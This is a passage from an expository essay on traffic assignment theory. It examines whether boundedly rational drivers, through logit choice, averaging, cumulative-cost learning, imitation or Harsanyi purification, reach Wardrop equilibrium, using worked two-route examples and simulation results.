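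A second reply is that a nearby equilibrium explains traffic only if traffic reaches it, and learning is more likely to fail when errors are small. In the averaging model with errors of 23 seconds, learning is stable only if drivers give the latest day a weight below about 9 percent. As the errors vanish, no fixed positive weight is low enough. This is a serious problem for the limit itself, but less so for equilibria near it. With the weight of 2.4 percent estimated in Ann Arbor, learning in the two-route example remains stable until the errors fall to about 6 seconds, when 9.97 travelers take route 1.

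The instability also depends on many drivers reacting to the same day's traffic at once. Qiao and Sun consider travelers who revise their routes one at a time, at random moments, using the logit formula and current costs. In the long run, their flows follow the finite-population distribution described earlier, which is close to the logit equilibrium when there are many travelers. This holds at any finite θ, so small errors alone do not prevent traffic from settling near Wardrop equilibrium. However, convergence can be extremely slow on some networks, and the travelers need up-to-date costs for every route.

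The objection thus succeeds for approximate equilibrium, because travelers with realistic limits can keep traffic close to the Wardrop split even if those limits never disappear. It does not affect Li and colleagues' conclusion about exact equilibrium.

### Fixed errors and larger costs

Another objection is that errors need not shrink, because flows also approach the Wardrop split if all travel times grow in proportion while the errors stay the same. These drivers judge time no better than before, which undermines the idea that the limit always involves perfectly rational people. It also implies that traffic should be closer to Wardrop equilibrium where differences in travel time are large compared with drivers' errors, which researchers could check.

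But travel times in any real city are finite, so this argument also yields only approximate equilibrium. It assumes that errors do not grow in proportion to travel time, which is doubtful because participants in the computer experiment responded to relative differences in travel time.

### Harsanyi's instability problem

Suppose the 15 travelers reach the exact Wardrop split, with 10 on route 1 and 5 on route 2, so that both routes take 20 minutes. Game theorists describe this split as a mixed strategy, in which each traveler takes route 1 with probability 2/3 and route 2 with probability 1/3. In 1973, Harsanyi identified a difficulty with such equilibria that arises even for perfectly rational people. Only these proportions keep the times equal, but no traveler has a reason to follow them, because she spends 20 minutes whether she always takes route 1, always takes route 2 or tosses a coin.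 If everyone tosses a coin, 7.5 people take each route on average, and the routes take 17.5 and 22.5 minutes.

*An Evolutionary Interpretation of Mixed-Strategy Equilibria* (Oechssler, 1994) quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who called the idea that people consult a lottery before they act "intuitively ridiculous". In a large population nobody has to randomize. For example, ten people could always take route 1 while the other five always take route 2. But Oechssler points out that one must then explain how the population reaches the right proportions when no individual has a reason to prefer either action.

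One answer is inertia. In Oechssler's model, players occasionally get a chance to change their action, and they switch to a best response to what everyone is currently doing unless they are already playing one. The two-route example has the same form as the two-action games he studies, in which this process always reaches a unique mixed equilibrium. For instance, if 12 people are on route 1, eventually exactly 2 of them will get the chance to switch on the same day. Both routes then take 20 minutes and nobody moves again. In some three-action games, however, the process circles a unique equilibrium forever.

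Li and colleagues consider inertia a strong assumption, because people who learn from experience must sometimes try other routes. But if people on each route do so at the same rate, more people leave the busier route than join it.

Imitation avoids this imbalance. Björnerstedt and Weibull proposed in 1994 that players copy successful actions and are more likely to copy common ones. Suppose that each day a tenth of the travelers copy the route of a randomly chosen traveler. On average, one of the ten people on route 1 reconsiders, with a 1/3 chance of copying someone on route 2. Half a person out of the five on route 2 reconsiders, with a 2/3 chance of copying someone on route 1. An average of a third of a person moves in each direction, so the split persists even though people keep switching.

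Purely random copying would preserve any other split equally well. Traffic moves toward 10 and 5 only if people also tend to copy those with shorter trips. Li and colleagues object that drivers do not know how many people use each route. But a driver could copy a colleague who makes the same trip without knowing those numbers.

### Purification

Harsanyi's own solution was to add to each player's payoffs a small random disturbance that the other players can't observe. Suppose each traveler has private reasons each day to find route 1 better or worse than its travel time suggests, perhaps because of an errand. The adjustment is equally likely to be anywhere between −s and s minutes. Each traveler then almost always strictly prefers one route and takes it without tossing a coin, though her choice looks random to everyone else.

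If route 1 is faster by d minutes, and d is at most s, a share (s + d)/(2s) of travelers prefer it. Combining this with the travel times gives x₁ = (300 + 15s)/(30 + 2s).

| Largest disturbance, s | x₁ | Time by which route 1 is faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9.00 | 2 minutes |
| 1 minute | 9.84 | 19 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 9.983 | 2 seconds |
| 0.6 seconds | 9.998 | 0.2 seconds |

As the disturbances vanish, the split approaches 10 and 5. Harsanyi's purification theorem states that in almost every finite game, any mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in which players with such disturbances use pure strategies. Li and colleagues point out that stochastic user equilibrium is one example of a game disturbed in this way.

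They present purification as a use of bounded rationality, since players don't know each other's exact payoffs. But in Harsanyi's model the disturbances are part of each player's actual payoff, so the traveler with an errand is choosing what is best for her. Purification can therefore show how perfectly rational people come to split two to one, but it doesn't explain Wardrop equilibrium by people's limitations.

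Oechssler reports Rubinstein's objection that the theory does not explain the source of the disturbances and that anything that affects payoffs belongs in the model. In traffic, the disturbances could come from errands, for example, or from the side of the street on which someone parks. But including them in the model gives the equilibrium of the disturbed game, which the exact Wardrop split again only approximates.

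A deeper objection concerns the last column of the table. As the disturbances shrink, the advantage of route 1 falls from 2 minutes to a fifth of a second, yet the ratio of travelers who prefer it rises from 3:2 to almost 2:1. Li and colleagues think it more reasonable to expect people to become indifferent as payoffs become similar. They base this on *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games* (Rosenthal, 1989), which requires the probability of using a strategy to be a nondecreasing function of its expected payoff. With a fixed s, the share of route 1 depends only on its time advantage and rises with it, so every row of the table satisfies that condition, but the limit violates it because two equally fast routes attract different shares.

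The theorem is consistent, because the share of people who choose a route does not measure how much they care about the choice. Someone may take a route that saves a fifth of a second while thinking the choice trivial. But real drivers cannot notice a fifth of a second, and their private reasons for preferring a route are rarely that small. The table's last row therefore describes people with superhuman judgment. With larger disturbances, the split is only near 10 and 5.

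The theorem also does not show that players learn these equilibria. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) studied people who play the same game repeatedly and form beliefs from past play. Players who maximize exactly settle on the required mixture only if their beliefs match the equilibrium precisely. If they need not maximize exactly, they can play any mixture of the equilibrium actions. Fudenberg and Kreps conclude that "something outside of payoff-maximization considerations is required" to produce the right proportions.

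Learning can converge to equilibrium in simple games with Harsanyi's disturbances. For games with two players, two actions each and a unique mixed equilibrium, Fudenberg and Kreps prove that a broad class of learning rules converges to the equilibrium of the disturbed game. With three actions each, *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* finds that an equilibrium's stability often depends on how the disturbances are distributed across the population.

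### Whether satisficing does better

Satisficers do not need exact proportions. If their band is 2 minutes, one traveler can move from route 2 to route 1 and everyone will still be satisfied. A tolerance can also remove the need to randomize. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) proves that, under weak conditions on what players know, a game with a mixed equilibrium also has an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies. For example, 16 travelers cannot form the Wardrop split of 10.5 and 5.5, but a split of 10 and 6 satisfies anyone who tolerates an extra minute.

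Satisficing also gives a reason for inertia. Simon's decision-maker stops searching once an option is good enough, so a satisfied driver stays on her route. For optimizers, we have to assume separately that drivers stay put when routes tie. Without the stopping rule, the band alone would still allow satisfied drivers to switch routes for no reason. If all 15 travelers choose routes by coin toss, the routes will differ by about 5 minutes and many travelers will be dissatisfied.

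However, the tolerance that makes a split easy to maintain also makes it arbitrary, so satisficing can explain why traffic stays near the Wardrop split but not why the split should be 10 and 5. A narrower band reduces the range of possible splits, but also the number of people who can switch before someone becomes dissatisfied. When the band reaches zero, only the exact split is acceptable and Harsanyi's problem returns.

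### Consistent with a limit, robust, or produced

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "explain", which can mean three different things. An equilibrium is consistent with a limit if some sequence of less and less bounded populations approaches it. It is robust if every population with small enough bounds has an equilibrium close to it. Bounded travelers produce it if their own adjustments lead them there while their rationality is still bounded.

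Some equilibria fail even the weakest test, consistency with a limit. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) uses disturbances like Harsanyi's to decide which equilibria are plausible in games where players move in turn.

An equilibrium can pass this test without being robust. If two roads each take 20 minutes regardless of traffic, every split is a Wardrop equilibrium. Travelers with suitably lopsided errors will split with 10 on one road and 5 on the other, however small those errors become, so this split passes the test. But logit travelers will divide evenly, however small their errors. In the usual two-route example, where congestion slows both routes, the Wardrop split is robust because all equilibria with narrow bands or small errors lie close to it.

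Travelers might never reach even a robust equilibrium. In Watling and Hazelton's network, where two routes delay each other, both routes cost 5 when each carries one unit of traffic. Because the costs and the flows are equal, this pattern is a logit equilibrium at every θ, and a slight change in the errors would shift it only a little. But if θ is greater than 2/3, drivers who learn from average costs move away from it after even the smallest disturbance, whatever weight they give to the latest day.

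A behavioral explanation therefore depends on the claim that bounded travelers produce the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues write that researchers study convergence and stability in day-to-day models in the hope of giving user equilibrium a behavioral justification. The averaging model already provides one for approximate equilibrium. In that model, travelers with θ = 1 who learn slowly enough will settle at 9.70 on route 1 while still making errors.

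Travelers who still choose imprecisely will split exactly 10 and 5 only if they have some reason to take route 1 twice as often as route 2 when both take 20 minutes. The reason can't be current travel times, which are equal. Li and colleagues look for it in travel times from earlier days, using a model in which travelers add these up instead of averaging them.

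## A learning model that reaches Wardrop equilibrium with bounded rationality

Horowitz's travelers average past travel times. Li and colleagues change that one step in their cumulative logit model, in which travelers add each day's cost to a running total:

sₖ(t) = sₖ(t − 1) + η cₖ(t − 1).

Here the old valuation keeps its full weight at every update, whereas the averaging model first multiplies it by 1 − η. Travelers still choose by the logit formula, so they are more likely to take a route with a lower total. Because the sensitivity r stays fixed and finite, they always give some probability to routes with higher totals.

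### Adding up travel times

Suppose that r = 0.1 and η = 1 in the two-route example, and that the 15 travelers know nothing at first, so both valuations are zero.

| Day | Total lead of route 1 so far (minutes) | x₁ | Time by which route 1 is faster that day (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 9.34 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 6.33 | 9.80 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 6.73 | 9.93 | 0.13 |
| Limit | 6.93 | 10 | 0 |

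The lead changes each day by that day's time difference. It approaches (ln 2)/r, or 6.93 minutes, which makes route 1 twice as popular as route 2. Both routes then take 20 minutes, so the lead stops changing and the split of 10 and 5 persists. People still prefer route 1 because it was about 7 minutes faster in total during the first week or so.

With the same r, averaging travel times leads the flow on route 1 to settle at 8.57 travelers, and route 1 stays 2.9 minutes faster. If travelers added up the times instead, a lasting difference of 2.9 minutes would increase route 1's total lead by 2.9 minutes every day and keep drawing people to it. With adding, flows can therefore settle only when all used routes take equal time.

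Slow routes lose their traffic in the same way. If the network includes the detour that always takes 22 minutes, its total grows by 2 minutes more each day than the totals of the other routes once they settle at 20. Traffic on the detour then shrinks by 18 percent a day and tends to zero, whereas in an ordinary logit equilibrium some traffic always remains on it.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model solves Harsanyi's instability problem, because travelers value the routes differently even though the routes now take the same time. Travelers would still lose nothing by choosing in other proportions, but the model predicts that they will keep their current ones because they still rate route 1 higher. At equilibrium, all used routes take the same time, so nobody loses time by choosing imprecisely between them.

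### When the process converges

In the journal version of their paper, Li and colleagues prove that flows converge to a Wardrop equilibrium from any finite initial valuations if either of two conditions holds:

- η shrinks to zero over time, but slowly enough that the sum of all its values is infinite;
- η is constant and less than 1/(2rL), where L measures how strongly route costs respond to travelers' choice probabilities.

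The theorem assumes that link costs vary smoothly and are monotone. Links may affect each other asymmetrically, as long as the asymmetry is not too large. The first condition works for any r, but travelers must not reduce the weight they give new information too quickly. If η is 1/2 on the first update, then 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the two-route example stops at 8.94.

The proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler distance between the equilibrium probabilities p* and the current probabilities p,

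D = Σₖ p*ₖ ln(p*ₖ/pₖ).

(With several origin-destination pairs, one can add up their distances, weighted by the number of travelers.) Adding ηcₖ to a route's valuation multiplies its probability by exp(−rηcₖ), after which all probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. For small rη, this changes the distance by approximately

−rη Σₖ cₖ(pₖ − p*ₖ) + (r²η²/2) × the variance of travelers' costs.

The sum in the first term is what the average traveler would save if everyone moved to the equilibrium pattern and costs stayed at today's levels. When costs are monotone, this saving is never negative, and under the theorem's assumptions it is zero only at equilibrium. The first term therefore pulls the flows toward equilibrium, while the second represents overshooting. On day 1 in the example, the terms are −0.083 and 0.031. The distance falls from 0.057 on day 1 to 0.004 on day 2 and 0.0004 on day 3.

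If η shrinks, overshooting becomes negligible, and the infinite sum ensures that the pull toward equilibrium does not run out. For constant η, Li and colleagues use a stronger property of the costs, cocoercivity, which means that two flow patterns can have very different costs only if the corresponding pull is also large. They deduce that the distance falls each day by at least (1 − 2rηL)/2 times the squared change in probabilities. Daily changes must then shrink to zero, and probabilities can stay constant only if all used routes have equal costs. Because the distance never increases, travelers also cannot abandon every route they need at equilibrium.

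This second condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. In the example, L = 15 because moving everyone onto a route adds 15 minutes to its time. With r = 0.1, the theorem guarantees convergence only for η below 1/3, but the table used η = 1. Near the equilibrium, the lead's deviation is multiplied by 1 − 6.67rη each day, so small deviations die out for any η below 3. The model converges from every starting point for η below 2.67, because the slope of the daily map then stays above −1 everywhere.

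Given the initial probabilities, flows depend on r and η only through their product, so when travelers are very sensitive (large r), η must be small for them to reach equilibrium. Overshooting explains this more directly than Li and colleagues' suggestion that travelers with a large r explore too few routes to find the equilibrium. Travelers in the model learn every route's cost whichever one they take, so trying a slow route gives them no extra information.

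Heavier traffic also makes overshooting more likely. With 60 travelers instead of 15, the product rη must be below 0.067 instead of 0.3, so the model no longer converges with r = 0.1 and η = 1. Tabenchmark's software documentation, *ADR-038 — Cumulative-logit day-to-day dynamics*, reports the same effect on the kind of network used to show the Braess paradox. The dynamics converged with 6 travelers at a constant η of 0.08, but failed to converge with 60 even at 0.02.

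### Simulated travelers

Li and colleagues tested the model on a network of two pairs of parallel links joined end to end, which 10 travelers can cross by four routes. They measured the distance from equilibrium by the relative gap, the share of total cost that people would save at frozen costs if everyone took the cheapest route. With η = 1 and r = 1, this gap fell below one part in a billion in under 30 days. At r = 2.5, the process failed to converge. When η shrank as 1/(t + 1), it converged even for r = 40. (With the cost functions exactly as published, r = 1 would be thousands of times too large for a constant η of 1, so the simulations must have measured costs in larger units.)

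In another experiment they divided the travelers into four equal classes with r = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The least sensitive class spread almost evenly over the four routes and the most sensitive abandoned two of them, but link flows were the same as if all travelers had been identical. The two-route example behaves similarly when 7.5 travelers have r = 0.1 and the other 7.5 have r = 0.5. In the first group 4.2 travelers take route 1 and in the second 5.8 do, 10 in total. Wardrop equilibrium therefore doesn't require drivers to behave identically, contrary to Sheffi's list.

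Starting valuations can affect route flows, but not link flows when these are unique. From 2,000 random starts on the four-link network, the model reached many different Wardrop equilibria. Li and colleagues also ran 2,000 starts on the Sioux Falls network, where a Wardrop equilibrium can use as few as 557 routes or as many as 770. Travelers chose among 1,238 routes, and every run ended with them using all 770 routes that are used in at least one equilibrium, and no others.

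In a follow-up, Li and colleagues proved that if the process converges, it ends at the Wardrop equilibrium with the smallest Kullback–Leibler distance from the initial choices, whatever the values of r and η. If every route has some traffic at the start, that equilibrium uses every route used in at least one Wardrop equilibrium.

The network made of two copies of the example shows how initial choices leave a permanent mark. Routes A–C and B–D together contain the same links as A–D and B–C. Each day's costs therefore cancel out of the ratio

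(A–C flow × B–D flow) / (A–D flow × B–C flow),

which never changes. If travelers start with zero valuations, the ratio is 1, and they reach the maximum-entropy pattern. If A–C starts out twice as popular as each of the other routes, the ratio stays at 2, and the flows approach the same pattern as in the weighted logit model that gives A–C double weight. A first impression can therefore determine who uses which route for good, without affecting the traffic on any link.

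A separate implementation, described in the tabenchmark documentation, confirms the central contrast. On a two-route network with r = 1, adding put 2.5 travelers on the first route, the Wardrop value, while averaging stopped at 2.37. According to the documentation, convergence under a shrinking η can be extremely slow when costs are large, and some small networks had still not converged after 300,000 simulated days.

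### What travelers must know

Like Horowitz's averaging model, the cumulative logit model assumes that every traveler learns the cost of every route every day.

The result changes if travelers add up only the times of their own trips. A route's total then grows only when they use it, so using a route makes it less attractive even if it is the fastest. In the long run, a traveler must spend as much total time on one route as on the other, because otherwise the difference between the totals would keep growing. In the two-route example this means x₁c₁ = x₂c₂, which gives 8.18 travelers on route 1 and travel times of 18.2 and 21.8 minutes. If travelers also learn the times of routes they did not take, x₁ is 8.82 when they give those times half weight and reaches 10 only when they give them full weight.

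Li and colleagues cite a precedent from psychology-inspired game theory, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth's 1998 reinforcement learning model, in which players favor the action with the greatest total reward. But reinforcement learners respond to the rewards they actually receive, so the precedent supports the assumption that people add up past outcomes, but not that they add up the costs of every option, including those they did not choose.

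The follow-up relaxes a different assumption, that travelers consider all routes from the start. Its travelers begin with a few routes and each day may add the one that was fastest the day before. Flows still converge to a Wardrop equilibrium if r is small enough. Travelers no longer need a complete list of routes, but someone must still tell them which route was fastest.

### What travelers must remember

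Adding without ever forgetting is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that a fraction δ of each valuation fades every day:

sₖ(t) = (1 − δ) sₖ(t − 1) + η cₖ(t − 1).

When valuations settle, sₖ = ηcₖ/δ, and choice probabilities are proportional to exp(−(rη/δ)cₖ). This is a stochastic user equilibrium with θ = rη/δ. The table shows the results for r = 0.1 and η = 1.

| Forgetting per day, δ | θ | x₁ | Lasting advantage of route 1 |
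|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 8.57 | 2.9 minutes |
| 10% | 1 | 9.70 | 36 seconds |
| 1% | 10 | 9.97 | 4 seconds |
| 0 | None | 10 | 0 |

Even slight forgetting moves the resting point away from exact Wardrop equilibrium. If part of route 1's 6.93-minute lead is forgotten each day, route 1 must stay slightly faster to maintain it.

The model with forgetting is Horowitz's averaging model rescaled, with update weight δ and sensitivity rη/δ. As δ falls to zero, the update weight shrinks and the sensitivity grows while their product stays fixed. The averaging model stays stable as errors vanish only if the two change together in this way. But exact convergence again occurs only in a limit where a bound on rationality disappears, this time the bound on memory.

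Li and colleagues point out that adding up travel times with a fixed r produces the same choices as taking plain averages with a sensitivity that grows in proportion to the number of days. After 100 trips, a total is 100 times the average, so r = 0.1 applied to totals is the same as r = 10 applied to averages. The standard deviation of travelers' errors is always 12.8 minutes in the total, but in the average it falls to 8 seconds after 100 trips and to 0.6 seconds after 1,250 trips, about five years of commuting. By then each route's total is around 25,000 minutes, and travelers still respond to a 7-minute difference between totals.

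Li and colleagues see no reasonable behavioral explanation for the version with growing sensitivity and prefer to describe travelers as keeping a total rather than an average. Both descriptions predict identical choices, so choice data alone cannot show that rationality remains bounded. That depends on whether the bound applies to errors in the total or in the average.

A traveler could avoid remembering huge totals by storing only the differences between routes. Li and colleagues suggest resetting the best route's valuation to zero each day, or counting only the time by which each route exceeded the day's fastest. Both variants produce the same flows. A stored preference of this kind resembles a habit and is more plausible than a sum of five years of travel times, but the model still requires that it not fade.

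Travelers' errors in the total do not have to stay the same size, either. If travelers misjudge each day's time independently, these errors grow with the square root of the number of days, and sensitivity to the total falls at the same rate. Flows in the example still approach 10, but more slowly, with about 9.83 travelers on route 1 after 100 days. The result therefore depends more on perfect memory than on a constant r.

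Forgetting also helps explain a puzzle in the simulations. When Li and colleagues slightly altered the growth rates in the averaging version, for example by setting η to 1/(t + 1)^0.99 instead of 1/(t + 1), four altered models failed to reach the target precision even after 100,000 days, while the original took less than a month. They say they do not know why. The likely reason is that the growing sensitivity no longer exactly cancels the discounting of old trips, so the influence of those trips fades slightly in two of the models and grows slightly in the other two. The mismatch shrinks only roughly in proportion to 1/t. After 100,000 days it is still around one part in a million per day, enough to keep the gap above one part in a billion.

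Alqithami (2026), in *Endogenous Information in Routing Games*, studies travelers with much shorter memories. If they remember only their last choice and a navigation service shows them an alternative, they reach a logit equilibrium in which each route is weighted by how often the service shows it. With suitable weights, this model can reproduce any split that uses every route. A service that showed route 1 twice as often as route 2 would sustain the Wardrop split of 10 and 5, where both routes take equal time. But with 25 travelers the Wardrop split is 15 and 10, so the service would have to change its weights, whereas travelers who add up costs adjust their own weights.

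With perfect memory, the valuations of unused routes grow without bound, which is unrealistic. After a year of 250 trips, the 22-minute detour is about 500 minutes behind the routes that take 20. Suppose the city then improves it to 15 minutes. Its total catches up by only 5 minutes a day, so for more than 90 working days fewer than 1 percent of travelers use it, even though it is now the fastest route. If the city waited five years to improve it, the delay would be almost two years. Li and colleagues interpret an infinitely bad valuation to mean that travelers find the route unacceptable, but an unacceptable route should become acceptable again when it improves. If travelers forgot 1 percent of the accumulated total each day, the detour would never fall more than 200 minutes behind.

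### Multiplicative weights and regret

The daily update multiplies each route's probability by a factor that depends on the route's latest cost, so computer scientists call it multiplicative weights. In the two-route example, flows settle at 10 travelers on each route when rη is 0.1. When rη is 0.35, the flow on route 1 alternates between 13.4 and 6.6 travelers. When rη is 1 and valuations start at zero, nearly everyone takes route 1 on two days out of three and route 2 on the third.

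A three-day cycle implies that the process also has cycles of every other length and some starting points from which it never settles into any cycle. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved this in 1975 for continuous one-dimensional processes like this one. Thiparat Chotibut and colleagues showed in 2020 that multiplicative weights become chaotic in this sense on two routes with linear costs when demand is high enough, unless the equilibrium split is even. The convergence theorem is consistent with these results because it requires a small or shrinking η.

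Even without convergence, average flows in the two-route example match the Wardrop split, as they do for error-free drivers who average past times. But trips in the three-day cycle again take much longer than at equilibrium.

Regret distinguishes these cases. It is the time travelers would have saved by taking the single route that was best in hindsight every day. In the two-route example, the 15 travelers' total regret per day is at least the average of 2(x₁ − 10)². If 10 of them had taken route 1 and 5 had taken route 2 each day, with travel times unchanged, their total daily saving would have been (c₁ − c₂)(x₁ − 10), which equals 2(x₁ − 10)² because c₁ − c₂ = 2(x₁ − 10). The best single route would have saved at least as much on average as this fixed split.

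Any way of learning that makes average regret vanish therefore brings flows close to 10 on all but a vanishing share of days. Travelers don't need to use the logit formula or add up costs. The same argument works on any network with separable, nondecreasing costs if the excess of the Beckmann potential replaces the squared distance, but it then shows only that flows are close in potential, not necessarily that route flows are close. Vanishing regret is still a demanding standard. Travelers who forget 10 percent a day settle at 9.70, where the average traveler could still save 13 seconds a trip by always taking route 1.

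### Imitation as a substitute for memory

Travelers who imitate each other produce almost the same flows as travelers who add up travel times. Suppose each traveler compares times every day with a randomly chosen colleague who makes the same trip. If the colleague was faster, the traveler switches to the colleague's route with a probability of 10 percent for each minute saved. Starting from an even split, the flow on route 1 is 7.5, 9.38, 9.81 and 9.94 on the first four days, compared with 7.5, 9.34, 9.80 and 9.93 when travelers add up times.

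The follow-up by Li and colleagues shows why. As the time between choices shrinks to zero, the cumulative logit model becomes the replicator dynamic, a standard model of imitation, except that time runs at a different speed. The logarithm of the ratio of route flows then changes in proportion to the difference in costs, just as the lead does, so the flows store the history that travelers would otherwise have to remember.

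This answers two objections, because imitators need neither a long memory nor the times of all routes. Each knows only her own time and one colleague's. But travelers who only imitate will never try a road that no one uses, such as a new or abandoned one. Occasional experimenting solves this problem but disturbs the equilibrium much as forgetting does. If 10 percent of travelers choose a route at random each day and the rest imitate, about 9.7 end up on route 1. If only 1 percent choose at random, 9.96 do.

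In discrete time, the equivalence is only approximate. On the four-link network, the size of the daily adjustment affected the route flows reached by imitation but not those reached by the cumulative logit model. Imitation came close to the maximum-entropy pattern only when the adjustments were small, and it then took more than 1,000 days to do so.

### Evidence on adding and averaging

Laboratory games give some evidence on whether people add up past payoffs or average them. The experience-weighted attraction model, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999, includes both rules as special cases. In the model, players keep a score for each action, and separate parameters determine how fast old scores fade, how much the payoffs of unchosen actions count, and whether scores accumulate or average. Camerer and Ho fitted it to three sets of experiments. Old scores generally kept 80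 to 100 percent of their weight from one round to the next, and the payoffs of unchosen actions counted about half as much as those of chosen ones. The parameter that separates adding from averaging varied across its whole range from game to game.

These estimates come from games, not commutes, and don't favor either rule in general. They cast doubt on giving unchosen options full weight, and they are consistent with forgetting of up to 20 percent a round. With 20 percent forgetting, about 9.5 people would still take route 1 if rη = 0.1 and travelers learn every route's time.

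Traffic data could provide a sharper test. The averaging model that Wu and colleagues fitted to trips in Ann Arbor is equivalent to adding up past travel times while forgetting 2.4 percent of the total each day. The local roads from the hospital are 0.9 minutes slower than the alternative. If that difference lasted and drivers forgot nothing, the estimated daily response would cut the local roads' share from a third to about 6 percent within 250 working days. Under averaging, the share could stay at a third. A stable share despite a lasting time difference would therefore be evidence against perfect memory, unless drivers like the slower road for other reasons.
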